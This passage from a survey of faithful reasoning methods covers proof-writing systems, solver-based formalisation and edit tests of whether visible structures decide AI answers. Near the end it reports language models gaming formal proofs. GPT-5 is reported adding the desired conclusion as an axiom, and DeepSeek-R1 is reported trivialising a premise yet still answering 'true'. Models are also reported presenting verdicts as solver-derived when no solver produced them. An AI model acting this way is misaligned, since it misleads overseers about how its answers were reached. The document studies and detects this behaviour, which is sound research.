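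One version also selected no llamas when asked to find them, presumably because the vector for "llamas" contained information about "eating" from the rest of the sentence, and no llama in the picture was eating. Hiding the other words fixed this. Training the "find" and "filter" modules beforehand on questions with known object locations helped further. Together, the two changes raised F1 to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the flexible counter.

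F1 measures whether a module performs the task it is named for, not whether its output determined the answer. The simplest counter adds up the probabilities it receives, so those probabilities fully determine the count, but they were still mostly wrong by the experts' standard.

On DROP, the modules select words in the passage. For each module, Subramanian and colleagues computed

$$I = -\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j\in s_i} p_j$$

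where $s_i$ is a stretch of text that the module should select and $p_j$ is the probability it gives to word $j$. Lower is better. A module that puts half of its probability on the one correct stretch scores 0.69. Supervising some of the modules' outputs during training improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5, and answers got slightly better too, from 65.3 to 65.7 on DROP's own scale.

The researchers also tried a module called "extract-answer", which predicts the answer straight from the text in one step. In systems trained without example programs, including this module raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 because it let the system bypass the visible steps, but it worsened the module score from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better).

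More faithful modules didn't always generalise better. On NLVR2, the least faithful system tended to do best on unfamiliar kinds of program. But on DROP, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 for a system trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than".

### Reversing an arrow in a logic graph

The most direct test of whether a logic graph decided the answer would be to change the relevant links, leave the text alone, and see whether the answer changes as logic requires. Huang and colleagues' ablations of DAGN can't show this, because they remove a whole type of node or edge and measure the effect on average accuracy.

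The typing question suits such a test well. Reversing only the arrow from "no keyboarding skills" to "no computer use" leaves none of the four options valid. Reversing the passage's other arrow as well makes every option valid except B. A system that reasons from its graph should then abandon B. If it still chooses B with about the same score, it must have got the answer from the text.

Reversing edge direction would mean moving two entries in the matrix $M$ in Logiformer and exchanging "implies" and "is implied by" in AdaLoGN. DAGN's edges are undirected, so the researchers would have to delete them instead.

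A changed answer could have another cause. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a study of how to evaluate explanations of graph networks, warns that removing edges can produce graphs unlike any in the training data, and that a network may behave differently for that reason alone. Reversing an irrelevant arrow in the same graph would control for this. Checking that the scores move in the direction logic predicts would also help.

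The answer might stay the same even if the network uses the graph when the graph agrees with the passage. The altered graph contradicts the passage, and the network might follow the passage when the two conflict. Researchers could also correct faulty graphs for questions the system got wrong and count how many answers become right. No one appears to have published either experiment for graphs built from ReClor or LogiQA questions.

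### Editing other kinds of structure

Researchers have edited individual parts of other visible structures. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers medical questions by finding a path through a knowledge graph, turning it into text and using that text to retrieve documents for a language model. The researchers remove one node, edge or section of the path at a time and check whether the answer changes.

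One question asks how to classify a baby whose missing kidneys led to low amniotic fluid, which led to underdeveloped lungs. The system answered "an association". When the researchers removed the label "has risk factor" from one link in the path, the system gave the correct answer, "a sequence". When they removed the whole link and the concepts at its ends, the answer went back to "an association". The label had some influence, but it's hard to see what line of reasoning would lead to the correct answer without the label and to the wrong one without the whole link. Editing the path can also change which documents are retrieved, so the experiment doesn't hold the text fixed.

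*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test described above. In this study, 12 language models fill in a structure and then give an answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer by judging each item in a rubric true or false, and the total mark follows by addition. The researchers then change some of the judgements, leave the student's answer unchanged, and ask for the total again. The other tasks use yes-or-no questions to check a claim, a database query to check a statement against a table, and a step-by-step trace to predict the output of a short computer program.

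The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer followed from the structure, before and after the edit. The averages cover all 12 models, and Qwen3-235B is the largest of them.

| Task | Average, own structure | Average, edited structure | Qwen3-235B, own structure | Qwen3-235B, edited structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking with a rubric | 63 | 58 | 83 | 83 |
| Checking a claim | 70 | 55 | 45 | 12 |
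| Checking a table | 29 | 48 | 66 | 77 |
| Predicting a program's output | 46 | 30 | 74 | 17 |

Somov and colleagues instead emphasise the percentage of cases in which the answer followed the structure both before and after the edit. On three of the tasks, this percentage is 18 to 24 points lower than the "own structure" figure. It can never be higher, because it adds a second condition, and some of the drop would appear even if models followed edited structures as often as their own.

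How much the models relied on the structure depended on the task. Models followed edited rubrics nearly as often as their own, and followed edited database queries more often. Qwen3-235B almost always ignored edits to a program trace, probably because it could work out the output from the code. Ignoring an edit that introduces an error gives the right answer for the actual program, but it also means that the trace, however clear, didn't decide the output.

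Models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for a doctor or teacher who corrects a mistake in the structure and expects the answer to change. However, the two kinds of edit aren't fully comparable, because the corrections all come from cases in which the model had filled in the structure wrongly, and those cases were probably harder.

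Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. When told to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, Qwen3-8B followed the rubric both before and after the edit in 63% of cases, up from 52%. On claim-checking, the same instruction lowered the percentage from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited structure raised the percentage for rubrics to 73% and left claim-checking at 29%.

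Taking the last step away from the language model worked best. Somov and colleagues had the model pass the structure to an ordinary program, which computed the answer by the fixed rule. The drop between the two figures then shrank to less than three points in most of the model and task combinations they tried. Because the program receives only the structure, the model can bypass an edit only by passing on something other than the edited structure, which a reader can detect by comparing the two.

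## Building the answer out of a written proof

Several systems from 2020 to 2022 were also designed to make the answer depend on the visible steps, but they used neural networks to make the inferences. They write a proof in plain English, in which each new statement follows from a few earlier ones. The input the network receives at each step determines whether the answer depends on the proof.

### Answers without proofs

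The work began with RuleTaker, which gives no proof. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa to mark a statement true or false given a list of facts and rules, such as "Charlie is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are kind". A program generated the lists at random, so general knowledge didn't help, and then applied the rules to find the right answers. Any statement that didn't follow from the list counted as false, a convention known as the *closed-world assumption*.

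Every inference in this task is modus ponens, the step that LReasoner and AdaLoGN had no rule for. The task doesn't include contraposition, and modus ponens alone could not produce the answer to the typing question, because someone who writes essays with a word processor doesn't meet the condition of either sentence in that passage.

After training on questions that need up to three inferences in a row, RoBERTa correctly answered 97.6% of questions that need five. Clark and colleagues left open whether this amounts to reasoning, but they tested which sentences the answers depended on. They took statements that RoBERTa had correctly marked true and deleted one sentence from the list at a time. When the deleted sentence was essential to every proof, the answer should have changed to false, and it did in 81% of cases. In the other 19%, RoBERTa still answered "true", and a reader could not have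 told from the output that the statement no longer had a proof.

### Two ways to write a proof

ProofWriter adds the missing proof. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained T5, a pretrained model that generates text, to write proofs in two ways. A shortened version of their example has three facts and four rules:

- F1: Charlie is blue.
- F2: Charlie is big.
- F3: Erin is young.
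- R1: If someone is blue then they are kind.
- R2: Kind people are young.
- R3: If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
- R4: If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

The question is whether Charlie is quiet. In the first mode, the model writes the answer and the whole proof in one go. In simplified notation, the output is:

> The answer is True. R3 gives c1 (Charlie is quiet) from F2 and c2 (Charlie is young). R2 gives c2 from c3 (Charlie is kind). R1 gives c3 from F1.

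T5 generates text from left to right, so it writes "True" before the first rule. The proof then runs backwards from the conclusion, and the intermediate statements come last. The written proof therefore can't have influenced the answer, and Tafjord and colleagues call such proofs post hoc.

In the second mode, the model derives one statement at a time:

1. From the seven sentences, it writes "Charlie is kind" and cites R1 and F1. The program adds the new statement to the list.
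2. From the eight sentences, it writes "Charlie is young" and cites R2 and the statement from step 1.
3. From the nine sentences, it writes "Charlie is quiet" and cites R3, F2 and the statement from step 2.

In this mode, the model's input doesn't include the question, so the model derives everything it can, including the irrelevant conclusion that Erin is big, since she is young and nothing shows that she is kind. When the model can derive nothing more, ordinary code looks for "Charlie is quiet" in the list and answers "true" only if it is there. The code also joins the steps into a *proof tree*, with the given facts at the tips of the branches and the final conclusion at the root.

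Tafjord and colleagues trained both modes on problems of up to three steps and tested them on up to five. They counted a proof as correct only if it exactly matched a valid one. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Steps needed | Whole proof: answers | Whole proof: proofs | One step at a time: answers | One step at a time: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 91.7 |
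| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

The whole-proof mode is slightly better at proofs of familiar length but much worse at longer ones. The other mode stays accurate on longer proofs because it treats a five-step proof as five one-step problems. On five-step questions, a smaller version of the whole-proof model got 92.3% of the answers right but only 12.4% of the proofs, so for about 80% of these questions it gave a right answer with a wrong proof.

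Even in the step-by-step mode, sentences outside the cited proof can affect the conclusion, because the model sees the whole list at each step and writes the conclusion before it cites any premises. Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, took cases that ProofWriter had got wrong, cut each list down to the essential sentences, and then put the others back one by one. From "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When "Steve is blue" was added, it concluded that *Dave* is quiet but cited the same two sentences. Sanyal and colleagues picked cases with known errors, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

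### Restricting what each step can see

Their own system (FaiRR) and a similar one called Selection-Inference close this gap by having one component pick the premises for each step and another draw the conclusion from those premises alone.

| System | Component | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| FaiRR | rule selector | the statement to prove, all facts, all rules |
| | fact selector | the statement to prove, the chosen rule, all facts |
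| | composer | the chosen rule and facts |
| Selection-Inference | selection | the question and all sentences |
| | inference | the chosen sentences |

For the last step about Charlie, FaiRR's rule selector should pick R3 and its fact selector should pick "Charlie is big" and "Charlie is young". The composer then has to write a conclusion from those three sentences, without the question as input.

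Let $q$ be the question and $C_t$ the list of sentences at step $t$. Selection-Inference chooses premises $s_t$, infers a new statement $f_t$ and adds it to the list:

$$s_t = \mathrm{Select}(q, C_t), \qquad f_t = \mathrm{Infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{f_t\}$$

The second formula contains neither $q$ nor $C_t$, so a sentence outside $s_t$ can affect $f_t$ only by changing which premises the selector picks, and the reader can see those. This is true by construction, whereas for the logic graphs the dependence was an open question. This guarantee also requires that the selector can't invent premises. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, found that their language model often invented premises when it wrote the selection freely, so they had it score the existing sentences and took the highest-scoring ones.

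The restriction lowered FaiRR's accuracy only slightly. On lists like those in training, it got 99.2% of answers and 98.8% of proofs right, compared with 99.8% and 99.7% for ProofWriter's step-by-step mode. FaiRR did better than ProofWriter when Sanyal and colleagues replaced the names with unfamiliar ones, but had no such advantage with unfamiliar adjectives. With the new names, it got 95.9% of proofs right, compared with ProofWriter's 88.4%.

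FaiRR's errors are also easier to locate. In a sample of 50 errors, the rule selector stopped too early in 80%, and the composer drew a wrong conclusion from the chosen premises in the other 20%. About a fifth of ProofWriter's errors were outputs that made no sense.

Creswell and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters for both components and tested the system on ten reasoning tasks. The system averaged 58.8%, compared with 41.3% when the same model wrote out its reasoning freely and 2.9% when it answered directly. The comparison with direct answering exaggerates the benefit, because answers had to match the expected wording exactly. When the model could choose from listed options, it scored 57.3% without writing any steps.

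The written steps show which premises the selector chose, but not why. Creswell and colleagues imagine a question about the colour of a lion, where the passage mentions one white lion and one green one. The steps would show which lion the system generalised from, but a reader would have to go back to the passage to find the other. The selector might even have reached the answer "white" first and then picked the premise that leads to it, and the written steps would look the same.

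The restriction doesn't make the conclusions correct either, since faithful steps can still be invalid. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, call a series of steps *connected* if every premise comes from the passage or from an earlier step. Their improved version of Selection-Inference is designed to produce connected steps, but a conclusion may still not follow from its premises. If the selector picks two unrelated sentences, for example, the inference component may produce nonsense. Creswell and Shanahan added a network that scores partial proofs and discards poor ones, which makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

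### Science questions and knowledge from pretraining

EntailmentBank tests proof trees on school science, where knowledge from pretraining could interfere. A model may well have learned in pretraining why astronauts need oxygen, but it can't have learned whether a made-up Charlie is kind. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) had three trained annotators write 1,840 trees, at about 20 minutes each. The average tree has 3.2 steps. One question is how a busy airport could best reduce air traffic congestion. Its tree first combines "a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes" with "airports have runways for airplanes". It then adds that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways rises, which leads to the conclusion that more runways would reduce congestion.

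The steps are looser than RuleTaker's. Dalvi and colleagues accept a conclusion if a person would typically infer it, so nobody can check a tree by applying fixed rules. Their system, EntailmentWriter, is a version of ProofWriter's whole-proof mode. It receives the question together with the correct answer and has to write the tree, so its scores measure proofs and say nothing about finding answers:

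| Sentences supplied | All premises correct (%) | Whole tree correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| only those in the reference tree | 89.4 | 35.3 |
| the same, plus irrelevant ones | 48.8 | 25.6 |
| 25 that a search program retrieved | 3.8 | 2.9 |

These scores are too strict, because several trees can be valid for one question. When people rated 50 trees of the easiest kind, they accepted 58%. But many errors were real. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees. In 47% of the faulty steps, the conclusion relied on information that was missing from the stated premises but present elsewhere in the input. An inference component that sees only its premises couldn't have used that information.

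It could still have taken it from pretraining. To find out how much systems rely on what they already know, Creswell and Shanahan turned EntailmentBank into a question-answering test and gave each question the sentences that belonged to another. They also removed the facts from ProofWriter problems and left only the rules, which makes a valid proof impossible. The table gives answer accuracy in percent for their system, without the network that scores partial proofs, and for two systems that write a whole proof followed by an answer:

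| System | Science, right sentences | Science, wrong sentences | ProofWriter, complete | ProofWriter, no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted steps | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Whole proof, then answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

Creswell and Shanahan conclude that only their system reliably uses its proof. The ProofWriter results support this conclusion about the other two systems, since removing the facts hardly affected either. The science results are weaker evidence. If most questions have four options, like the airport one, guessing would give about 25%, so scores of 30% and 23% don't necessarily involve outside knowledge. The restricted system could score lower than that because it was allowed to answer "unknown".

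The system also did suspiciously well on the problems without facts. It answered "unknown" to 69.7% of them and gave the correct answer to 29.5%, so nearly all of its "true" or "false" answers were right, even though no valid proof existed. The researchers had kept only the rules needed for the real proof, and these may have revealed the answer. In this dataset, the last component, which turns the final inference into "true" or "false", also receives the question, so it may have matched the question to a rule.

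Swapping the context tests the whole system at once. Giving the inference component premises that contradict common knowledge would test it more directly. One of Creswell and colleagues' ten tasks came close to this, with statements such as "wolves are afraid of mice", and Selection-Inference got every question right. This is good evidence that the component uses its premises when the inferences are very simple. In EntailmentBank, however, the premises are true, so a component that relied on its pretraining instead would often write the same conclusion.

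Restricting the steps doesn't always give the best accuracy. On the science questions with irrelevant sentences added, Creswell and Shanahan's full restricted system got 72.9% right. An unrestricted proof writer with the same final component and a similar search got 76.2%, but its proofs contained made-up facts in 40% of the problems, compared with none for the restricted system.

### Scoring and training proofs since 2025

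Stronger models have made the old accuracy figures obsolete. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on ProntoQA, a set of five-step problems much like ProofWriter's. Answering directly, GPT-4o got 98.8% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 100%. The researchers also retried Selection-Inference on four datasets, and it beat direct answering on one with GPT-4o and on two with DeepSeek-R1. Its main appeal now is therefore that readers can inspect its reasoning.

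A correct answer still didn't guarantee a valid proof. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge every step that the models wrote. When the models were given a few worked examples, every step was valid in only 7.6% of GPT-4o's solutions and 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. Judging errors could explain some of the failures, but not most of them. In a manual check of 200 steps, the judge's verdicts were right over 98% of the time. With 98% accuracy per step and independent errors, it would still pass about 74% of flawless 15-step solutions.

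Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, produced fully valid solutions 4.5% of the time before training on proofs in ordinary language and 40.9% of the time after. Its accuracy on the dataset with the longest proofs rose from 41.0% to 67.5%. The training proofs had up to 15 steps, and accuracy fell by roughly 10% on problems that needed 16 to 19. Training also reduced the share of solutions with no unnecessary steps from 17.4% to 8.5%, which gives a reader more to check. Training on proofs in logical symbols gave fewer fully valid solutions (35.0%), but nearly twice as many in which each step made only a single inference.

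Language models can now also draw such trees from real texts. In *ARCHE* (2025), a model turns the introduction of a scientific paper into a tree of inferences, and an automatic check sends faulty trees back for correction. But no simple program can check whether a step in ordinary English follows from its premises, and automatic scores are a poor substitute for human judgement. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, compared several scoring methods with human ratings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their own method scored 0.34 on ProofWriter and 0.17 on EntailmentBank, while a language model acting as judge scored 0.00 and 0.07. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.17 means that the method ranks two proofs in the same order as people do about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

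*StepProof* (2025) describes a stricter system for mathematics, which translates each sentence of a proof into a formal language and has a program verify it before moving on to the next.

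## Translating the question into formal logic for a solver

*Formalisation* means translating ordinary language into the formulas of a formal logic. A *solver* is a program that derives consequences from formulas by fixed, sound rules. LReasoner also extracted formulas and applied two built-in rules to them, but a pretrained model chose the answer. In the systems below, the language model mainly translates, and the solver's result determines the answer.

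### From sentences to a result

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, divide the work into three stages. A language model writes the formulas, a solver derives a result from them, and a fixed rule or another call to a language model turns the result into an answer. The choice of solver depends on the problem:

- Pyke applies if–then rules to facts, which suits problems like ProofWriter's.
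- Prover9, a theorem prover, handles statements with "all" and "some".
- A constraint solver handles puzzles about order. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue_book > yellow_book, where both are positions from 1 to 5.
- Z3, which searches for values that make a set of formulas true, handles the LSAT's puzzles about schedules and assignments.

If the solver can't run the formulas, Logic-LM sends the error message back to the language model along with examples of common mistakes, and the model tries again. This repairs faults such as an undefined variable, but not a formula that runs and means the wrong thing, because the solver never receives the passage and so returns no error.

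*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses only Prover9. A language model translates each problem ten times, the prover runs every translation, and the most common result becomes the answer. With GPT-4, LINC answered 98.3% of a sample of ProofWriter problems correctly, 26 points more than GPT-4 reasoning in words. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by people in more natural English, LINC scored 72.5% and GPT-4 alone scored 75.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant in a paired test.

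Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then answer the question themselves, without the solver. The models did no better this way than when they answered directly, so the gains on ProofWriter came from the solver rather than from writing the formulas.

### Two translations that both run

*First-order logic*, the language that Prover9 uses, has predicates such as Nurse(x), meaning "x is a nurse", and two quantifiers, ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is an x such that"). "Some nurses work nights" becomes ∃x (Nurse(x) ∧ Nights(x)). A prover can combine this with "everyone who works nights gets a bonus" to derive that some nurse gets a bonus. It cannot derive that every nurse does, a mistake that LReasoner's rules allowed.

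A correct translation of the typing passage is:

$$\forall x\,(\neg \text{Skills}(x) \rightarrow \neg \text{Computer}(x))$$
$$\forall x\,(\neg \text{Computer}(x) \rightarrow \neg \text{Essays}(x))$$

Option B becomes ∀x (Essays(x) → Skills(x)). To test it, the solver assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction:

1. If B is false, there is someone, call her *a*, for whom Essays(a) and ¬Skills(a) both hold.
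2. The first premise and ¬Skills(a) give ¬Computer(a).
3. The second premise and ¬Computer(a) give ¬Essays(a).
4. This contradicts Essays(a), so B follows from the premises.

The search finds no contradiction for the other options. Z3 can also produce a counterexample, such as a good typist who has never learned to use a word processor.

Now suppose the language model reverses the second conditional:

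$$\forall x\,(\neg \text{Essays}(x) \rightarrow \neg \text{Computer}(x))$$

This formula also runs, but option B no longer follows from it. The solver proves only option C, which is the same statement as the formula. The formula is well formed and the proof is valid, so neither a syntax check nor a check of the proof would find a mistake.

In general, let $\Gamma$ be the formulas for the passage and $\psi$ the formula for a statement. The solver returns

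$$\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } \Gamma \text{ and } \neg\psi \text{ contradict each other}\\ \text{false} & \text{if } \Gamma \text{ and } \psi \text{ contradict each other}\\ \text{uncertain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The guarantee covers only the relation between $\Gamma$ and $\psi$, not the relation between $\Gamma$ and the passage. Pan and colleagues therefore claim that the reasoning is faithful only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Researchers in this field often call a translation faithful if it preserves the meaning of the text, but the word can also mean showing the steps that produced the answer. Even the reversed formula is faithful in this second sense, though it is a wrong translation, because the solver had nothing else to work from.

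Reversing an arrow must change a solver's answer as logic requires, whereas it remained an open question whether this would happen with the logic graphs.

### What translations lose

Even a translation that looks right sentence by sentence can leave out something the proof needs. In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. The model translated these as:

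- for every x and y, if Person(x), Reads(x, y) and Book(y), then Gains(x, Knowledge)
- Reads(Harry, Walden)

Prover9 couldn't derive that Harry gains knowledge. Olausson and colleagues point out that the logical translation is missing Person(Harry), which the text doesn't state because no reader needs to be told that Harry is a person. The translation is also missing Book(Walden), although the text does state that Walden is a book.

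The choice of predicates can also hide information. One translation turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician. The prover could not derive from this that Heinrich Schmidt was German, because solvers don't interpret the words in a predicate's name.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), argues that nobody can judge a formula on its own, because it represents a sentence only relative to a list of symbols, the meaning assigned to each symbol, and a set of background assumptions. "Every student passed some exam" could use a relation Passed(x, y) between students and exams, a single predicate PassedSomeExam(x), or a relation that also includes grades. All three can be correct, but with the second, no solver can work out which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent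 grades. Most systems output the formula and leave the meanings and assumptions implicit.

### Formulas that run and formulas that are right

Researchers usually report two rates for such systems. The *execution rate* is the share of questions whose formulas the solver could run. The second rate is the share of those questions it answered correctly. If questions whose formulas could not be run count as wrong, overall accuracy is the product of the two rates.

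In LINC, 38% of the translations by StarCoder+, a small open model, contained syntax errors, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4. Newer models make far fewer syntax errors, so the second rate now matters more. But that rate counts right answers, which wrong formulas can also produce, as Brunello and colleagues note. For example, a model might translate the first typing sentence with "if and only if" instead of "if", which would mean that everyone with keyboarding skills can use a computer. The passage doesn't support that, but B would still be the only option that follows.

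In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise both rates on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical puzzles from the LSAT. For each puzzle, GPT-4 drafts 20 plans in ordinary language, each listing the people or objects involved and how to translate each constraint. GPT-4 then writes a Z3 program from each plan. The system discards every program under which no option is correct or more than one is, and takes a vote among the rest.

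| System with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT | Usable program (%) | Right when usable (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | 32.6 | 60.0 | 19.6 |
| Draft-and-Prune, 1 plan | 43.3 | 84.1 | 36.4 |
| Draft-and-Prune, 20 plans | 91.7 | 85.5 | 78.4 |

In Draft-and-Prune, a program counts as usable only if it also passes the check on the number of options. The extra attempts would help much less without that check, since accuracy was only 45.1% with 20 plans and no discarding.

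In the typing question, reversing the first conditional leaves no valid option and reversing both leaves three, so the system would discard either translation. But reversing only the second makes C the single correct option, so that translation would pass the check. On AR-LSAT, programs that ran and passed the check still gave wrong answers to about 13% of all puzzles. Ni and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee a correct meaning. The method also relies on knowing that exactly one option is right, which exam writers guarantee but which can't be assumed for questions about contracts or medical guidelines.

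Stronger models leave a solver less room to improve accuracy. Draft-and-Prune raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 83.0% to 93.8%, but Kimi-K2.5 scored slightly higher by reasoning in words (95.7%) than with the solver (95.4%). Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 and three other strong models one attempt per question with each method on three easier benchmarks. The average difference between the methods was less than one point for every model.

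The solver helped more on the longer, artificially generated problems. On problems of 14–17 steps, reasoning in words kept 62% of the accuracy it had on problems of 1–2 steps, while the solver pipeline kept 77%. The pipeline still lost accuracy because the language model has to use more predicates consistently in longer problems and gets more of them wrong. The solver itself doesn't get worse at long proofs.

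### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Real documents leave far more unsaid than exam puzzles do. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The labels in an existing dataset reflected how a person would interpret the contract. The researchers relabelled examples by strict logic, counting a statement as entailed only if it follows without further assumptions.

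The relabelling changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral". In one example, a clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of disclosure. Another clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The researchers labelled "may include verbally conveyed information" as neutral because it assumes that speech is one of those ways, though many readers would call it entailed. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and mostly disagreed about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

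The researchers then added closely matched variants, for a total of 610 examples, and tested five models. In the first method the model simply gives a verdict. In the other two it translates the pair into formulas, and either the model or Z3 decides. The model's instructions were to produce a verdict by running the solver, but it had no solver to run. Accuracy in percent:

| Model | Direct verdict | Formulas, model decides | Formulas, Z3 decides | No usable Z3 program |
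|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and logical faithfulness. They say models score higher because they fill in assumptions, while Z3 returns "neutral" whenever an assumption is missing from the formulas. The error patterns partly support this. When Claude gave a direct verdict, it answered "entailed" instead of the correct "neutral" on 20.3% of all examples, and with Z3 this fell to 3.9%. With DeepSeek's formulas, Z3 made the opposite error on 21.5% of all examples, returning "neutral" when the right label was "entailed".

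But missing everyday assumptions can't explain that second kind of error, because statements that depend on them are already neutral under the new labels. The formulas must have lost something that the annotators found in the clause. The size of the trade-off is also uncertain. Unusable programs count as wrong answers, and without them Z3 would be about as accurate as the model's own verdict for GPT-OSS and Llama. The published figures for Claude conflict, because the errors by type add up to 12% but the accuracy in the table implies an error rate of 25.5%. If the lower figure is right, Z3 was more accurate than Claude's own verdict.

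More important for inspection, the models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as if a solver had derived it, when running Z3 on the formulas gave "neutral". This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding unusable programs. A reader who saw the formulas with a verdict beneath them would assume that the verdict had been derived from them. Some of these verdicts were right even though the formulas hadn't produced them.

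Running the solver removes that problem only if its result reaches the user unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026) show in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a model can repeat the solver's result correctly and still give the user the opposite conclusion if other text in its input misleads it. They recommend using ordinary code to compute the final answer from the result.

### Formulas that fit the desired answer

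When one model writes both the formulas and the proof, it could get a proof accepted by changing the formulas. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this, using 303 logic problems and Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. The model states the premises as *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof, so a false axiom can make almost anything provable.

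First, the models wrote axioms and proof together, and 87–99% of their outputs passed Lean's check. When the models could choose their answer, 94–98% of their definite answers were right, and they reported "uncertain" for many other problems. The researchers then told the models to prove the answer "true" and, separately, the answer "false" for every problem. An accurate translation should allow at most one of these proofs. Both succeeded for only 3–5% of the FOLIO problems, mostly because the problems themselves contained contradictions. In the other cases, the models usually reported failure.

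Hinting that a literal translation might not be enough had some effect. With the hint, 17 of 49 wrong answers came from inaccurate translations, compared with 12 of 75 without it. These counts may be too low, because another language model judged the translations. That model missed a case in which "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adores.

Next, the researchers had the model write the axioms first, then gave them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion the model was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 did this only once, but its translations were sometimes wrong from the start.

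One problem shows both patterns. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the further assumption that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, found no proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "in the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the point that this would make the theorem trivial, but the model still reported "true", which matches the answer key.

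A simple program can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the two lists of axioms. It could also prevent them by taking only the proof from the second stage. DeepSeek-R1's change is harder to find because the answer is right, the proof is valid, and the axioms stay the same throughout. The language model that judged translations also did not detect the error. A person comparing the premise with its formula would notice it, if they knew what the symbols meant and had a reason to look.

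### Checking formulas against a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check translations without asking another language model. Their program analyses each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. It works out every reading the rules allow and converts each one into a formula. Z3 then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them. If $\varphi$ is the model's formula and $\chi$ a reading, Z3 looks for a situation in which one is true and the other false:

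$$\neg(\varphi \leftrightarrow \chi)$$

If no such situation exists, the program certifies the formula. If it has tried all the readings it can convert and none matches, it rejects the formula. In every other case, such as when the sentence has too many readings to list, it abstains.

To see how this affects answers, Clark and Katz had three small language models translate the problems and let a simple solver answer them. A problem gets an answer only if every sentence in it has a usable formula. The table compares using the first formula that runs with using only certified ones:

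| | First formula that runs: right, of all problems (%) | Right, of those answered (%) | Certified only: right, of all problems (%) | Right, of those answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5 | 85.2 | 25.5 | 100 |
| RuleTaker | 85.3 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 100 |

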